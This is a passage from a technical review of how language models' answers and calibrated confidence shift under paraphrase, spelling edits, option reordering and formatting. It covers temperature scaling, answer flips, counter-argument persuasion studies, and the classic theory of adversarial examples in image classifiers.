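Most wrong answers did not change, and many of them were confident. Gemma-3-4B gave 825 wrong answers with at least 80% confidence on the original text. In total, 209 of its wrong answers flipped, so at least 616 of the confident ones did not. Asking those questions again in a slightly different form would not have revealed these errors.

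### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. It divides every logit *z* by the same positive number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In temperature scaling, a temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Testers choose the value that gives the correct answers the highest probabilities on a separate set of questions. The formula is the same as for the temperature setting that controls randomness, but temperature scaling changes only the reported probability, not the model's choice of answer.

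Suppose two answers have logits of 5 and 3, a gap of 2. At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence in the first answer is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. At a temperature of 2, the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. The first answer still has the higher probability, because dividing two numbers by the same positive number never changes which is larger.

If a rewording moves the gap by 2.5 towards the second answer, the new gap is −0.5 at a temperature of 1 and −0.25 at a temperature of 2, so the answer flips in both cases. Temperature scaling divides the margin and the shift by the same factor, so it cannot prevent a flip or cause one.

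Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence without changing its answer. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to a version of UnifiedQA that had already had some training to improve calibration, the expected calibration error on the harder benchmarks fell from 14.4 to 7.5 points, while accuracy stayed at 43.1%. Changing the answer requires changing the model or its input. When they retrained the model that had chosen "respiration", the probability of "photosynthesis" rose to 0.83.

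Temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the higher-confidence answer if the questions have more than two options. Suppose one answer leads a single serious rival by 2 logits, and another leads three equal rivals by 3.2 logits. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 88% and 89%. At a temperature of 2, they are 73% and 62%, so the order reverses. The order of the logit margins is the same at every temperature, so margins are safer for comparing questions across studies that scale differently.

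### Why 90% means different things in different models

Yu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their six models on 840 original French questions, then applied these temperatures to the edited versions of other questions.

| Model | Temperature fitted on original text | Temperature fitted on heavily edited text | 90% confidence after scaling | ECE on heavily edited text, unscaled | ECE with the original temperature |
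|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 94% | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 87% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 86% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 76% | 16.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 75% | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 72% | 16.6 | 3.1 |

The fourth column is calculated for a question with two options. An answer with 90% confidence has a logit gap of 2.2. Dividing that gap by Qwen3-32B's temperature changes the confidence to 94%, and dividing it by Gemma-3-27B's changes it to 72%. A rule like "accept answers above 90%" would be cautious for Qwen3-32B and lax for Gemma-3-27B. To reach 90% after scaling, Gemma-3-27B would need an unscaled confidence of 99.5%, while Qwen3-32B would need only 86%.

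Temperature scaling does not make the models equally stable at the same confidence. Among answers that went from right to wrong under heavy editing, the logit margin narrowed about three times as much in the Gemma models as in the Qwen models. After dividing by each model's temperature, the average narrowing was 1.6 to 1.8 in the Gemma models and 1.0 to 1.2 in the Qwen models. Different logit scales therefore explain much of the difference, but a threshold for predicting stability would still need testing on each model.

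The temperatures transferred well to the misspelled text. Each model's original temperature reduced its ECE at both levels of editing, and temperatures fitted on the edited questions differed from the originals by at most about 4%. One reason is that confidence and accuracy fell by similar amounts. Heavy editing lowered average confidence by 0.5 to 1.5 points and accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the model.

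Calibration can change within one confidence range even when overall calibration remains good. Qwen3-14B's answers in the 40–50% confidence range had an average confidence of about 46% both before and after heavy editing, but their accuracy fell from 51% to 34%, while overall ECE barely moved. Different questions fall into that range after editing, so this doesn't mean that particular answers got worse, but a user who relied on the original accuracy for that range would overestimate the new accuracy. The single temperature also made the probabilities worse on some of the seven tasks, and fitting one for each task reversed most of that damage.

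A change in subject matter can affect calibration more than a change in spelling. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one group of benchmarks, but the best value for their test benchmarks was 1.13.

Full paraphrases may also be harder than typos. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, Faghih and colleagues found that all 13 models were on average 3.3 to 6.4 points less accurate across the rewordings than on the original wording. Some of that loss probably comes from faulty paraphrases. If confidence did not fall by a similar amount, a temperature fitted on the original wordings would leave the models overconfident on the paraphrases.

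Conformal prediction, another way to express uncertainty, may also become unreliable when questions are reworded. It returns a set of answers, sized to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a test that sets the size using original questions and then applies it to reworded ones. The standard guarantee assumes that the original and reworded questions come from the same distribution, so it needs extra conditions to hold for the reworded ones.

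### Whether confidence survives a rewording

Jiang and colleagues noticed that a model's confidence depends on the answer's wording. In a question about Addison, who had practiced for months before a driving test, the model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04, but gave "dedicated" 0.94 when that word replaced it. Summing the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option reduced the ECE slightly, from 5.7 to 5.1 points on the easier benchmarks.

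In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) applied ten ways of estimating confidence to 11 models on four sets of factual questions. Each model answered the same questions under ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured how much the confidence varied among the versions that produced equivalent answers.

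They also sampled ten answers to each question under a single prompt, to check whether confidence changed when the answer did. Their sensitivity score is roughly how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. These are the averages over all models for four of the ten methods:

| Source of the confidence | ECE on SciQ (science questions) | ECE on PopQA (factual trivia) | Standard deviation across instructions, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
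|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the generated words | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Confidence was fairly steady across instructions, but not necessarily accurate. On PopQA, stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 2 points but was wrong by 61 points on average. The comparison excludes every version of the instructions that changed the answer, so it shows only that confidence is steady when the answer stays the same.

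Low sensitivity can be a problem when an answer flips. If a model gives one answer with 90% confidence and, after a rewording, a different one with 90% confidence, at least one figure is misleading. But low sensitivity is reasonable when two answers are nearly tied and might deserve 48% and 45%.

Xia and colleagues ran a simulation to show that calibration tests can miss a confidence score's failure to distinguish between different answers to the same question. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty and created a score that depended only on that difficulty, not on the answer. The score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 for separating right from wrong answers.

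Matta and colleagues gave a Qwen reasoning model two phrasings of the same question for each of 1,500 facts and ran each phrasing 16 times. When they measured confidence as the share of runs that gave the same answer, it differed by 0.163 on average between the two phrasings. The difference was only 0.025 for the two methods that asked the model about its own answer, but their scores were almost always close to 1 and so had little room to vary. These two methods were also worse calibrated on short factual questions, with calibration errors (on a similar scale to the ECE) of 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.251 for the share of runs.

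Chance explains part of the 0.163. If the main answer appears in 80% of runs, two sets of 16 runs of the same phrasing would differ by about 0.11 on average. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it. More runs should reduce the effect of chance, yet in a smaller test of six other models, increasing the number of runs from 4 to 16 raised the spread across phrasings from 0.44 to 0.51.

Larger models were not steadier. In the Llama 3 family, the spread rose from 0.25 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.63 for the 70-billion-parameter model. These figures contradict Matta and colleagues' statement that smaller models are more sensitive. The smallest models may look steady because their answers vary so much that their confidence is low under every phrasing. The test covered only 35 facts.

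*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) corrects the probabilities before comparing them and reports a more favorable result. The corrected probabilities stayed equivalent under paraphrase in 93.8% of cases in one setting and in all cases in another, but they were less stable when the same information was presented in a different order.

### Asking in several ways

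If a model's confidence changes with the wording of a question, a tester can ask it in several ways and pool the answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether this estimates uncertainty better than asking the same question repeatedly. For 1,000 questions from each of two factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they compared 12 answers to one wording with two answers to each of six paraphrases. They measured uncertainty by how much the meanings of the 12 answers in each set varied.

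They call their measure calibration, but it is the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. If a model gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be perfect, but its expected calibration error (ECE) could still be large.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|
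| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base 7B, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base 7B, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Using several wordings helped the two chat models but made almost no difference to the base model, which had not been further trained to act as an assistant. In a separate comparison with GPT-3.5, paraphrasing and sampling at a higher temperature both improved the AUROC, but only the higher temperature lowered accuracy.

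### Does sensitivity to wording cause miscalibration?

Cox and colleagues suggest that a model learns to respond to particular strings of words instead of their meaning, so its answers to one wording misrepresent its uncertainty about the question. The opposite reading is that uncertainty causes both the answer flips and the errors. When two answers are nearly tied, a rewording can easily reverse them, and the chosen answer is more likely to be wrong.

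The base model's results are hard to reconcile with the first account. Cox and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in its answers came from differences between wordings of a question. With two wordings and six answers to each, the share was 34% on TriviaQA, about twice the 16.7% they expected from a model that ignores wording. The base model was therefore sensitive to wording, yet its uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better than the chat model's did, and pooling answers across several wordings barely improved that separation.

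The chat model's share was only slightly higher, at 38%, and its results may have another explanation, which is that post-training simply enlarged its logits. Suppose a model has a logit gap of 2, or 88% confidence. Twelve runs would then all give the same answer about 22% of the time. If training triples every logit, the gap becomes 6 and all 12 runs agree about 97% of the time, so repeated runs rarely reveal any uncertainty. A rewording that used to shift the gap by 2.5 now shifts it by 7.5 and still flips the answer. The model is no more sensitive to wording than before, but its uncertainty now shows up almost only when the wording changes. The share of variation between wordings would also rise, because answers vary less within each wording.

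The French results also suggest that much miscalibration comes from the scale of a model's confidence scores. On the original text, Gemma-3-27B had an ECE of 16.4 points and Qwen3-8B had 4.7, although heavy editing changed similar shares of their answers (5.4% and 5.9%). Temperature scaling removed most of Gemma's excess error without changing any answers, so sensitivity to wording cannot have been its main source. In a small test by Matta and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning also reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.271 to 0.212, but the spread of its confidence across phrasings hardly changed (0.498 and 0.488).

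Shared uncertainty explains why errors and flips tend to fall on the same questions, but it does not fully explain miscalibration. A model is miscalibrated when its confidence is too high or too low for its accuracy, so an uncertain model can be perfectly calibrated if it reports low confidence.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score that subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the average change in the answer probabilities under rewording. The score is high when the probabilities change a lot but the entropy is low. They argue that persistently high scores guarantee a minimum calibration error. That can't hold in general if the calibration test uses only the original wordings. A model could be 95% confident in every answer and 95% accurate on those wordings, giving an expected calibration error of zero, and still change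 half of its answers when the questions are reworded.

Frequent answer flips make a model miscalibrated if the test includes the rewordings and the model stays confident after a flip. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be right, so each such pair is at most 50% accurate. If a share *f* of questions flip, accuracy over both wordings is at most 1 − *f*/2. A model with 95% confidence on every wording can be calibrated only if no more than 10% of its answers flip. At 70% confidence, the limit is 60%.

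In Gemma-3-4B, flips explain only a small part of the errors. Averaged over the original and heavily edited questions, 38% of its answers were wrong. Questions where the answer flipped contributed 7 percentage points, and wrong answers that stayed the same contributed 31.

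## When confident answers change

In its strongest form, the near-tie explanation implies that answers with wide margins stay the same. The evidence so far is mixed. In the French spelling tests by Yu and colleagues, heavy editing overturned fewer than 1% of the Qwen models' right answers outside the narrowest quarter of margins. Yet about one in 20 of the clearest verdicts from Yorke's judge model changed on a plain rerun. Whether confident answers are stable depends on what changes in the input and how often a change produces an unusually large shift.

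### How often confident answers flip

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compares the choices of decision models, which pick from a fixed list of options and report a confidence with each choice, when the same options appear in two orders. On one question, the model Jev chose "Can't be determined" in one order and "the physician" in the other, with confidences of 0.43 and 0.34. On another, it chose "the physician" both times, at 0.94 and 0.92. Average confidence was lower on questions where the choice flipped than on those where it didn't in 79 of the 82 combinations of model and dataset that had any flips, and the median gap was 0.19.

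Repeating the runs changed none of the 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7. This is strong evidence that these models' confident answers don't change when a run is repeated. The evidence on reordering is weaker, because comparing average confidence can hide confident flips. If nine flips have a confidence of 0.4 and a tenth has 0.95, the average is only 0.46.

In a chest X-ray test, Sadanandan and Behzadan chose an entropy threshold on half of the PadChest questions and applied it to the other half, keeping the most certain 21% of answers. At least one paraphrase changed the answer in 1.6% of these cases, about an eighth of the rate for all answers. That is one or two flips among about 90 answers, and the interval runs from 0% to 3.3%. In the tests that reordered options, answers in the most confident groups flipped more often, at 7% to 8%. *JevOut* reports far higher rates,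 but it used a search to select added text for its effect on the model.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for answers that move from reliably right to confidently wrong. They selected factual questions that a model answered correctly on repeated tries, then asked each one again with a new introduction, such as a childlike request for help with a school project. For each answer that was now wrong, they measured the probability the model assigned to the first word. This probability was at least 0.5 for about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors, and at least 0.9 for about 20% of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions.

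Changes like these require large shifts in the logits. With two options, going from 90% confidence in the right answer to 90% in the wrong one moves the gap between their logits from 2.2 to −2.2, a shift of 4.4. But the introductions did more than reword the question. One described two students taking a test on which most people get some answers wrong, and it contained deliberate spelling mistakes, which may make errors more likely. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The results show that confident flips occur in such models, but not how often a simple paraphrase causes one.

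### Why one rewording fails and another does not

The margin on the original question is the same for all of its rewordings, so it cannot explain why only some of them cause an error. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 multiple-choice questions and six rewrites of each, such as adding a red herring or restructuring a sentence as "It was ... that ...". Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly. It answered 193 (8.1%) of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions incorrectly. These errors involved 93 questions, and for 92 of them the model answered at least one other rewrite correctly.

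The original margin predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen and 0.787 for Gemma 4 31B. So in a random pair of one failed and one successful rewrite, the failed one had the wider original margin about 13% of the time for Qwen and 21% for Gemma. Hu and colleagues then measured how far the rewrite had moved the hidden state by a certain layer and how much that difference grew over the next few layers. Adding these two measurements to the margin raised the AUROC to 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma.

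Some of that gain is unsurprising because, in Qwen, the measurements came from layers 52 and 54 of 64, after the model has done most of its computation. They also require running the rewrite, so they can't show in advance which answers will flip. When Hu and colleagues applied the same score to another benchmark, where Qwen made only 15 errors, the margin alone did better (0.956 against 0.926).

The failed rewrites did involve large shifts. Hu and colleagues replaced the rewritten prompt's hidden state at layer 54 with the original question's. This raised the correct option's margin by an average of 4.8 logits and corrected 81% of the errors. With two options, a shift of 4.8 logits can overturn an answer given with 99% confidence. But these cases were chosen because they failed, which inflates the average. A large shift also does not mean that the original margin was wide.

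A later experiment presented rewritten questions with the answer options in four orders. Thirty-two rewrites caused an error in at least one order, but 28 of them did so in only one, and none did so in all four. The rewrites usually caused errors only when combined with a particular option order, and rarely made the model consistently prefer a wrong answer.

Sadrieh (2026), in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, similarly found that results depended on the particular combination of prompt phrasing and question. Across four models, the interaction between the two accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual questions, and for more than 70% on some tasks, including one that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A phrasing that works badly for one question may work well for another, so averaging over questions hides much of the instability.

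### The 76-point format swing

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting details such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 and the largest was 56. They took the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so replies in the wrong format do not explain these gaps.

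Near-ties could produce a spread of 7.5 points, but they cannot produce one of 76 on their own. For accuracy to fall by 76 points, at least 76% of the questions must go from right to wrong. If shifts are random, a question with two tied answers flips 50% of the time and one with four tied answers flips 75% of the time, so even a test made up entirely of four-way ties would, on average, have only 75% of its answers flip.

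The better format must also have scored at least 76%. A calibrated model would get only about half of its two-way ties right, so most of its answers under that format can't have been near-ties.

A large shift towards one answer could explain the result. For example, a model might answer 1,000 four-choice questions correctly, with the correct answers split equally among the four labels. In each question, the correct label leads every rival by 4 logits, which gives 95% confidence. If a new format then adds 5 logits to the first label, the 250 questions for which that label is correct stay right, and the other 750 answers flip to it. Accuracy drops from 100% to 25%, and the model originally had 95% confidence in every answer that flipped.

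Sclar and colleagues did not measure margins, so they cannot confirm that this happened. A model could instead have had tiny margins that were almost always on the right side, and then a small shared shift would have been enough. That model would be severely underconfident, with accuracy far above the probabilities it gave its answers. Either way, the shifts must have had a common direction, which the random model leaves out.

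In more recent studies, sensitivity to prompt format differs widely between models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts, in which format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) gives Qwen-2.5-72B an average index of 0.024, meaning that format hardly affected its accuracy, and Phi-4 an index of 0.763. Much of this sensitivity comes from replies that the scoring program could not read. Across 140 combinations of model, task and format, accuracy and the share of readable replies had a correlation of 0.825. When the prompt asked for JSON, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with code-block markers, only 2.8% were readable, and 0.7% counted as correct. These figures do not show that the format changed Phi-4's underlying answers.

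### What moves answers about chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan used their PSF-Med benchmark to test nine models that answer questions about medical images. On questions from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, the share of paraphrases that changed the answer ranged from 3.3% to 36.8%. The rate would be higher under the benchmark's formal definition, which counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had flip rates of 19.3% and 22.8%, but they were tested only on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips in other models.

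The share of answers that changed depended heavily on the type of paraphrase. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Asking about a finding in a different way, such as "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", changed 25% to 35%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan studied 158 flips by MedGemma 4B to find a cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was much more active for formal clinical wording than for casual wording, with an activity of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". Formal questions shifted the model toward answering "no". Larger changes in this feature between two wordings tended to come with larger changes in the margin (a correlation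 of 0.71).

Removing the feature's contribution recovered an average of 45% of the yes/no margin, or 1.31 logits, which suggests that the rewordings had moved the margin by roughly 3 logits. But it reversed only 23 of the 158 flips (15%), so other causes must also contribute. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the 158 cases "high-confidence" flips because the answer had clearly changed and the two questions were very similar, so the original margins were not necessarily wide. The feature shows how tone can push many answers in the same direction, but not how many confident answers it overturns. At least one flipped answer had been very confident, since the pleural effusion answer described earlier started with a margin of 8.75 logits.

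A low flip rate can also come from ignoring the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a blank gray picture, and separately with another patient's X-ray. The results cover 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present:

| Model | Flip rate under paraphrase | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
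| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The largest model flipped least but seems to have relied least on the image. CheXagent doesn't fit this pattern, since it flipped more than MedGemma-4B and also relied less on the image. Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off between stability and reliance on the image, but they show that stability alone is not evidence that a model is using the X-ray.

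### Unchanged answers can hide large shifts

A rewording that cuts a margin from 5 logits to 0.5 shifts it by 4.5 without changing the answer, while one that cuts a margin from 1 to −0.1 flips the answer with a shift of only 1.1. A test that compares only labels will count the first answer as stable, even though it is now close to flipping.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, looked for hidden movement of this kind in models that answer questions about images. They altered the images and left the questions alone. In the smallest Qwen3-VL model, at least one alteration flipped the answer for 37.6% of images. They also compared how far each alteration moved the model's internal state with the typical distance between the states for two unrelated images:

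| Change to the image | Answers that flipped | Internal movement, as a share of the distance between unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting it sideways or vertically | 6.2% | 4% |
| Rotating it | 12.2% | 9% |
| Adding text such as "Answer is X" | 19.2% | 78% |

More than 80% of answers stayed the same when text was added, although the model's internal state moved almost as far as it would for a different picture. Wani and colleagues conclude that a stable answer can hide an unstable process. Their 78% figure overstates the shift, because they measured it partly on the text the model wrote in reply, and a changed reply moves the state by itself. Readings taken before the model began to answer also moved most for added text, but they stayed much more similar to the originals. Added text that names an answer is also closer to an instruction than to an irrelevant change. Random letters flipped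 only 6.4% of answers, and empty boxes flipped 4.3%.

The size of a change in a model's hidden state is a poor guide to whether its answer will flip. Hu and colleagues took 72 rewritten questions that had produced errors in their Qwen tests and moved the hidden state for each halfway back towards that of the original question. The correct option's margin rose by 2.15 logits, and 51% of the errors disappeared. A change of the same size in a random direction raised the margin by 0.01 and corrected 3%. Most directions have almost no effect on the answer, so a large change may matter less than a small one in a direction that does affect it. A shrinking margin is more direct evidence that an answer may flip. Wani and colleagues found that margins declined smoothly as they removed detail from images, so margins can show that an answer is becoming less secure before it changes.

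### Changes that only look like confident flips

The most obvious other cause of apparent confident flips is a paraphrase that changes the question, since a confident model should then change its answer. This does not seem to explain most flips in the studies that checked. In the chest X-ray test described earlier, leaving out such rewrites made little difference to the number of flips. Hu and colleagues had an AI system screen 600 of their rewrites for changed meaning, and it rejected three of the six kinds entirely. Qwen went wrong on 8.6% of the rewrites that passed and 7.4% of those that failed, so changed meaning probably did not cause most of the errors. The screening was crude, and Hu and colleagues treat its labels as preliminary.

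An answer in the wrong format can also look like a flip. Suppose a prompt asks for "positive" or "negative", and after a rewording the model replies, "The reviewer clearly loved this film." A program that looks for the exact label marks the reply wrong, although the model's judgment hasn't changed. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested five small models at temperature zero on 150 prompts and five variants of each. Among prompts that asked for a label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies to the variants contained the correct label. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as outside the set of allowed answers, but that share may include some ordinary wrong choices, since the two shares add up to 100%.

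Reading the probabilities of the options directly avoids this problem. But if the model would have written a sentence instead of a label, each label may have a tiny probability, and the margin between the labels then describes a choice the model was not about to make.

A counter-argument gives the model new content. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question, and if it was right, it read the argument and answered again. The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The average share abandoned rose from 48.7% to 55.7% when models were told that they had written the argument themselves.

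These rates are alarming for anyone who uses models in debates, but they do not measure answer flips, in which a model reacts to something irrelevant, such as a synonym. A model that accepts a plausible but false argument has made an error of judgment. In the persuasion tests in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models with lower initial confidence were more likely to change their answers. In the conversations where an answer changed, the model's stated confidence began at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell in every round until the change. This gradual decline is consistent with each new argument making the model less sure, and it does not occur when a rewording changes the answer at once.

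### Stable wrong answers

Wrong answers can be very stable, and right answers are often less stable than a single test suggests. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of TruthfulQA's original questions correctly, but Faghih and colleagues found that it was right on every paraphrase for only 58.5% of them.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked each question in 30 paraphrases and also varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. They sorted the wrong answers by whether any variation produced the right one. If one did, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. Confabulations are confident only in the sense that the model did not say it was unsure, so some may have had narrow margins. The wrong answer can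 also change from one attempt to the next.

For the typical recoverable error, or semantic illusion, only about five of the 30 paraphrases (17%) led Gemma to the right answer, and about four (13%) led Llama to it. If five of the 30 work, a tester who tries five paraphrases at random will miss all the working ones 37% of the time, and one who tries ten will miss them 11% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that their labels settled after about ten paraphrases, though further paraphrases could still change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion. A wrong answer that persists through two or three rewordings is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

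## The comparison with adversarial examples

Confident answers are much easier to overturn when someone searches for a change that will do it. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered in a small way that would not matter to a person but makes a model get it wrong. The best-known cases come from image classification. Adversarial examples resemble answer flips, but the changes that cause them are far from ordinary.

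### Searching for a wrong label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each image, they chose a wrong label and used an optimization method to find a very small change to the pixels that would make the classifier give that label. The image classifier AlexNet labeled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the typical change to a pixel was 0.0065.

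Random changes caused far fewer errors than changes found by search. For a small network that read handwritten digits, changes found by search made every answer wrong with an average size of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a faster method. For each pixel, they computed whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error, then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. In their best-known example, the classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence. After each pixel was changed by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, it labeled the photograph "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

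This flip involved a large shift, even though the model started with only 58% confidence in "panda". "Gibbon" started with at most the remaining 42%, and "panda" ended with at most 1%, so the gap between them moved by at least 4.9 logits. High confidence in the wrong label was typical. The method made one digit classifier wrong on 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. But a different kind of network, confident only near its training examples, misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes. The confidence of an error found by search therefore depends on the model as well as on the search.

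### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which a model's top two labels are exactly tied. An input's distance to it is the size of the smallest change that would flip the label. For a linear classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give the distance to the boundary between labels *a* and *b* as

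$$\text{distance} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{\|\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the logit gap. The bottom is the length of the difference between the two labels' weights, which measures how fast the gap can change as the input changes. If two images both have a margin of 3 logits, and the weight differences have lengths 2 and 30, their distances to a flip are 1.5 and 0.1, so the second image is 15 times closer. A margin is therefore a good guide to distance only among inputs whose gaps change at similar speeds.

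Unlike confidence, distance does not depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a model's weights doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the distance stays the same while the confidence rises.

Distance is harder to apply to text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a thousandth. A paraphrase is a jump to a different input rather than a small move from the original. A short distance shows that some small change to the model's internal numbers would flip the answer, but there may be no sentence a person might write that would produce that change.

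### Why a search is stronger than chance

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the power of small changes with a linear model. Suppose the gap between two labels is a weighted sum of *d* inputs, and every weight has the same size *w*, some positive and some negative. Each input may change by ε, up or down. If every change goes in the direction that reduces the gap, all the effects add up:

$$\text{aligned shift} = d\,\varepsilon\,w$$

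If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\text{random spread} = \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon\,w$$

The aligned shift is larger by a factor of √*d*, which is 100 when there are 10,000 inputs.

With ε = 0.01 and *w* = 0.05, for example, the aligned shift is 5 logits and the random spread is 0.05. The aligned change turns a margin of 3, or 95% confidence, into a gap of 2 in favor of the wrong label. A random change would have to be 60 standard deviations from its average to flip the same answer. Random changes can flip only near-ties, and they flip an answer with a margin of 0.05 only 16% of the time. In this model, the near-tie explanation holds for random changes but not for searched ones.

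The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs have nonzero weight, the aligned shift is 0.05, the random spread is 0.005 and the ratio is 10.

Trying many random changes and keeping the worst is a much weaker search than aligning every input. If shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, the largest of 100 independent shifts towards the rival answer averages about 2.0 logits, and the largest of 1,000 averages about 2.6. Testing a few paraphrases and counting the worst is therefore fairly close to the random case. A method like that of *JevOut*, which searched for harmful context to add, falls somewhere between random changes and full alignment.

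Neural networks are not linear, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √*d* factor still holds approximately if the decision boundary is flat enough. They also considered searches limited to *m* randomly chosen independent directions. The smallest change that flips the label is then about √(*d*/*m*) times the distance to the boundary, or only ten times that distance when *m* is 1% of *d*. On four image classifiers, the sizes of the measured changes were on average within 10% of this prediction, even when *m* was 1% of *d*.

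The type of network tested in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) behaves like many linear pieces joined together. Adversarial directions crossed significantly more pieces than random directions did, so an image and its adversarial version do not usually lie on the same piece. This challenges the simplest version of the linear account, which assumes that they do. It doesn't contradict the measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, because a surface made of many pieces can still be nearly flat overall.

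### What random errors reveal about adversarial ones

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the argument round. If random noise with standard deviation σ on each input causes errors at a rate μ, then a linear model must have an error at distance

$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal function Φ. This is the normal-shift formula solved for the distance. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Noise of that kind on a small color image of 3,072 numbers has a total size of about 5.54, which is 24 times as far.

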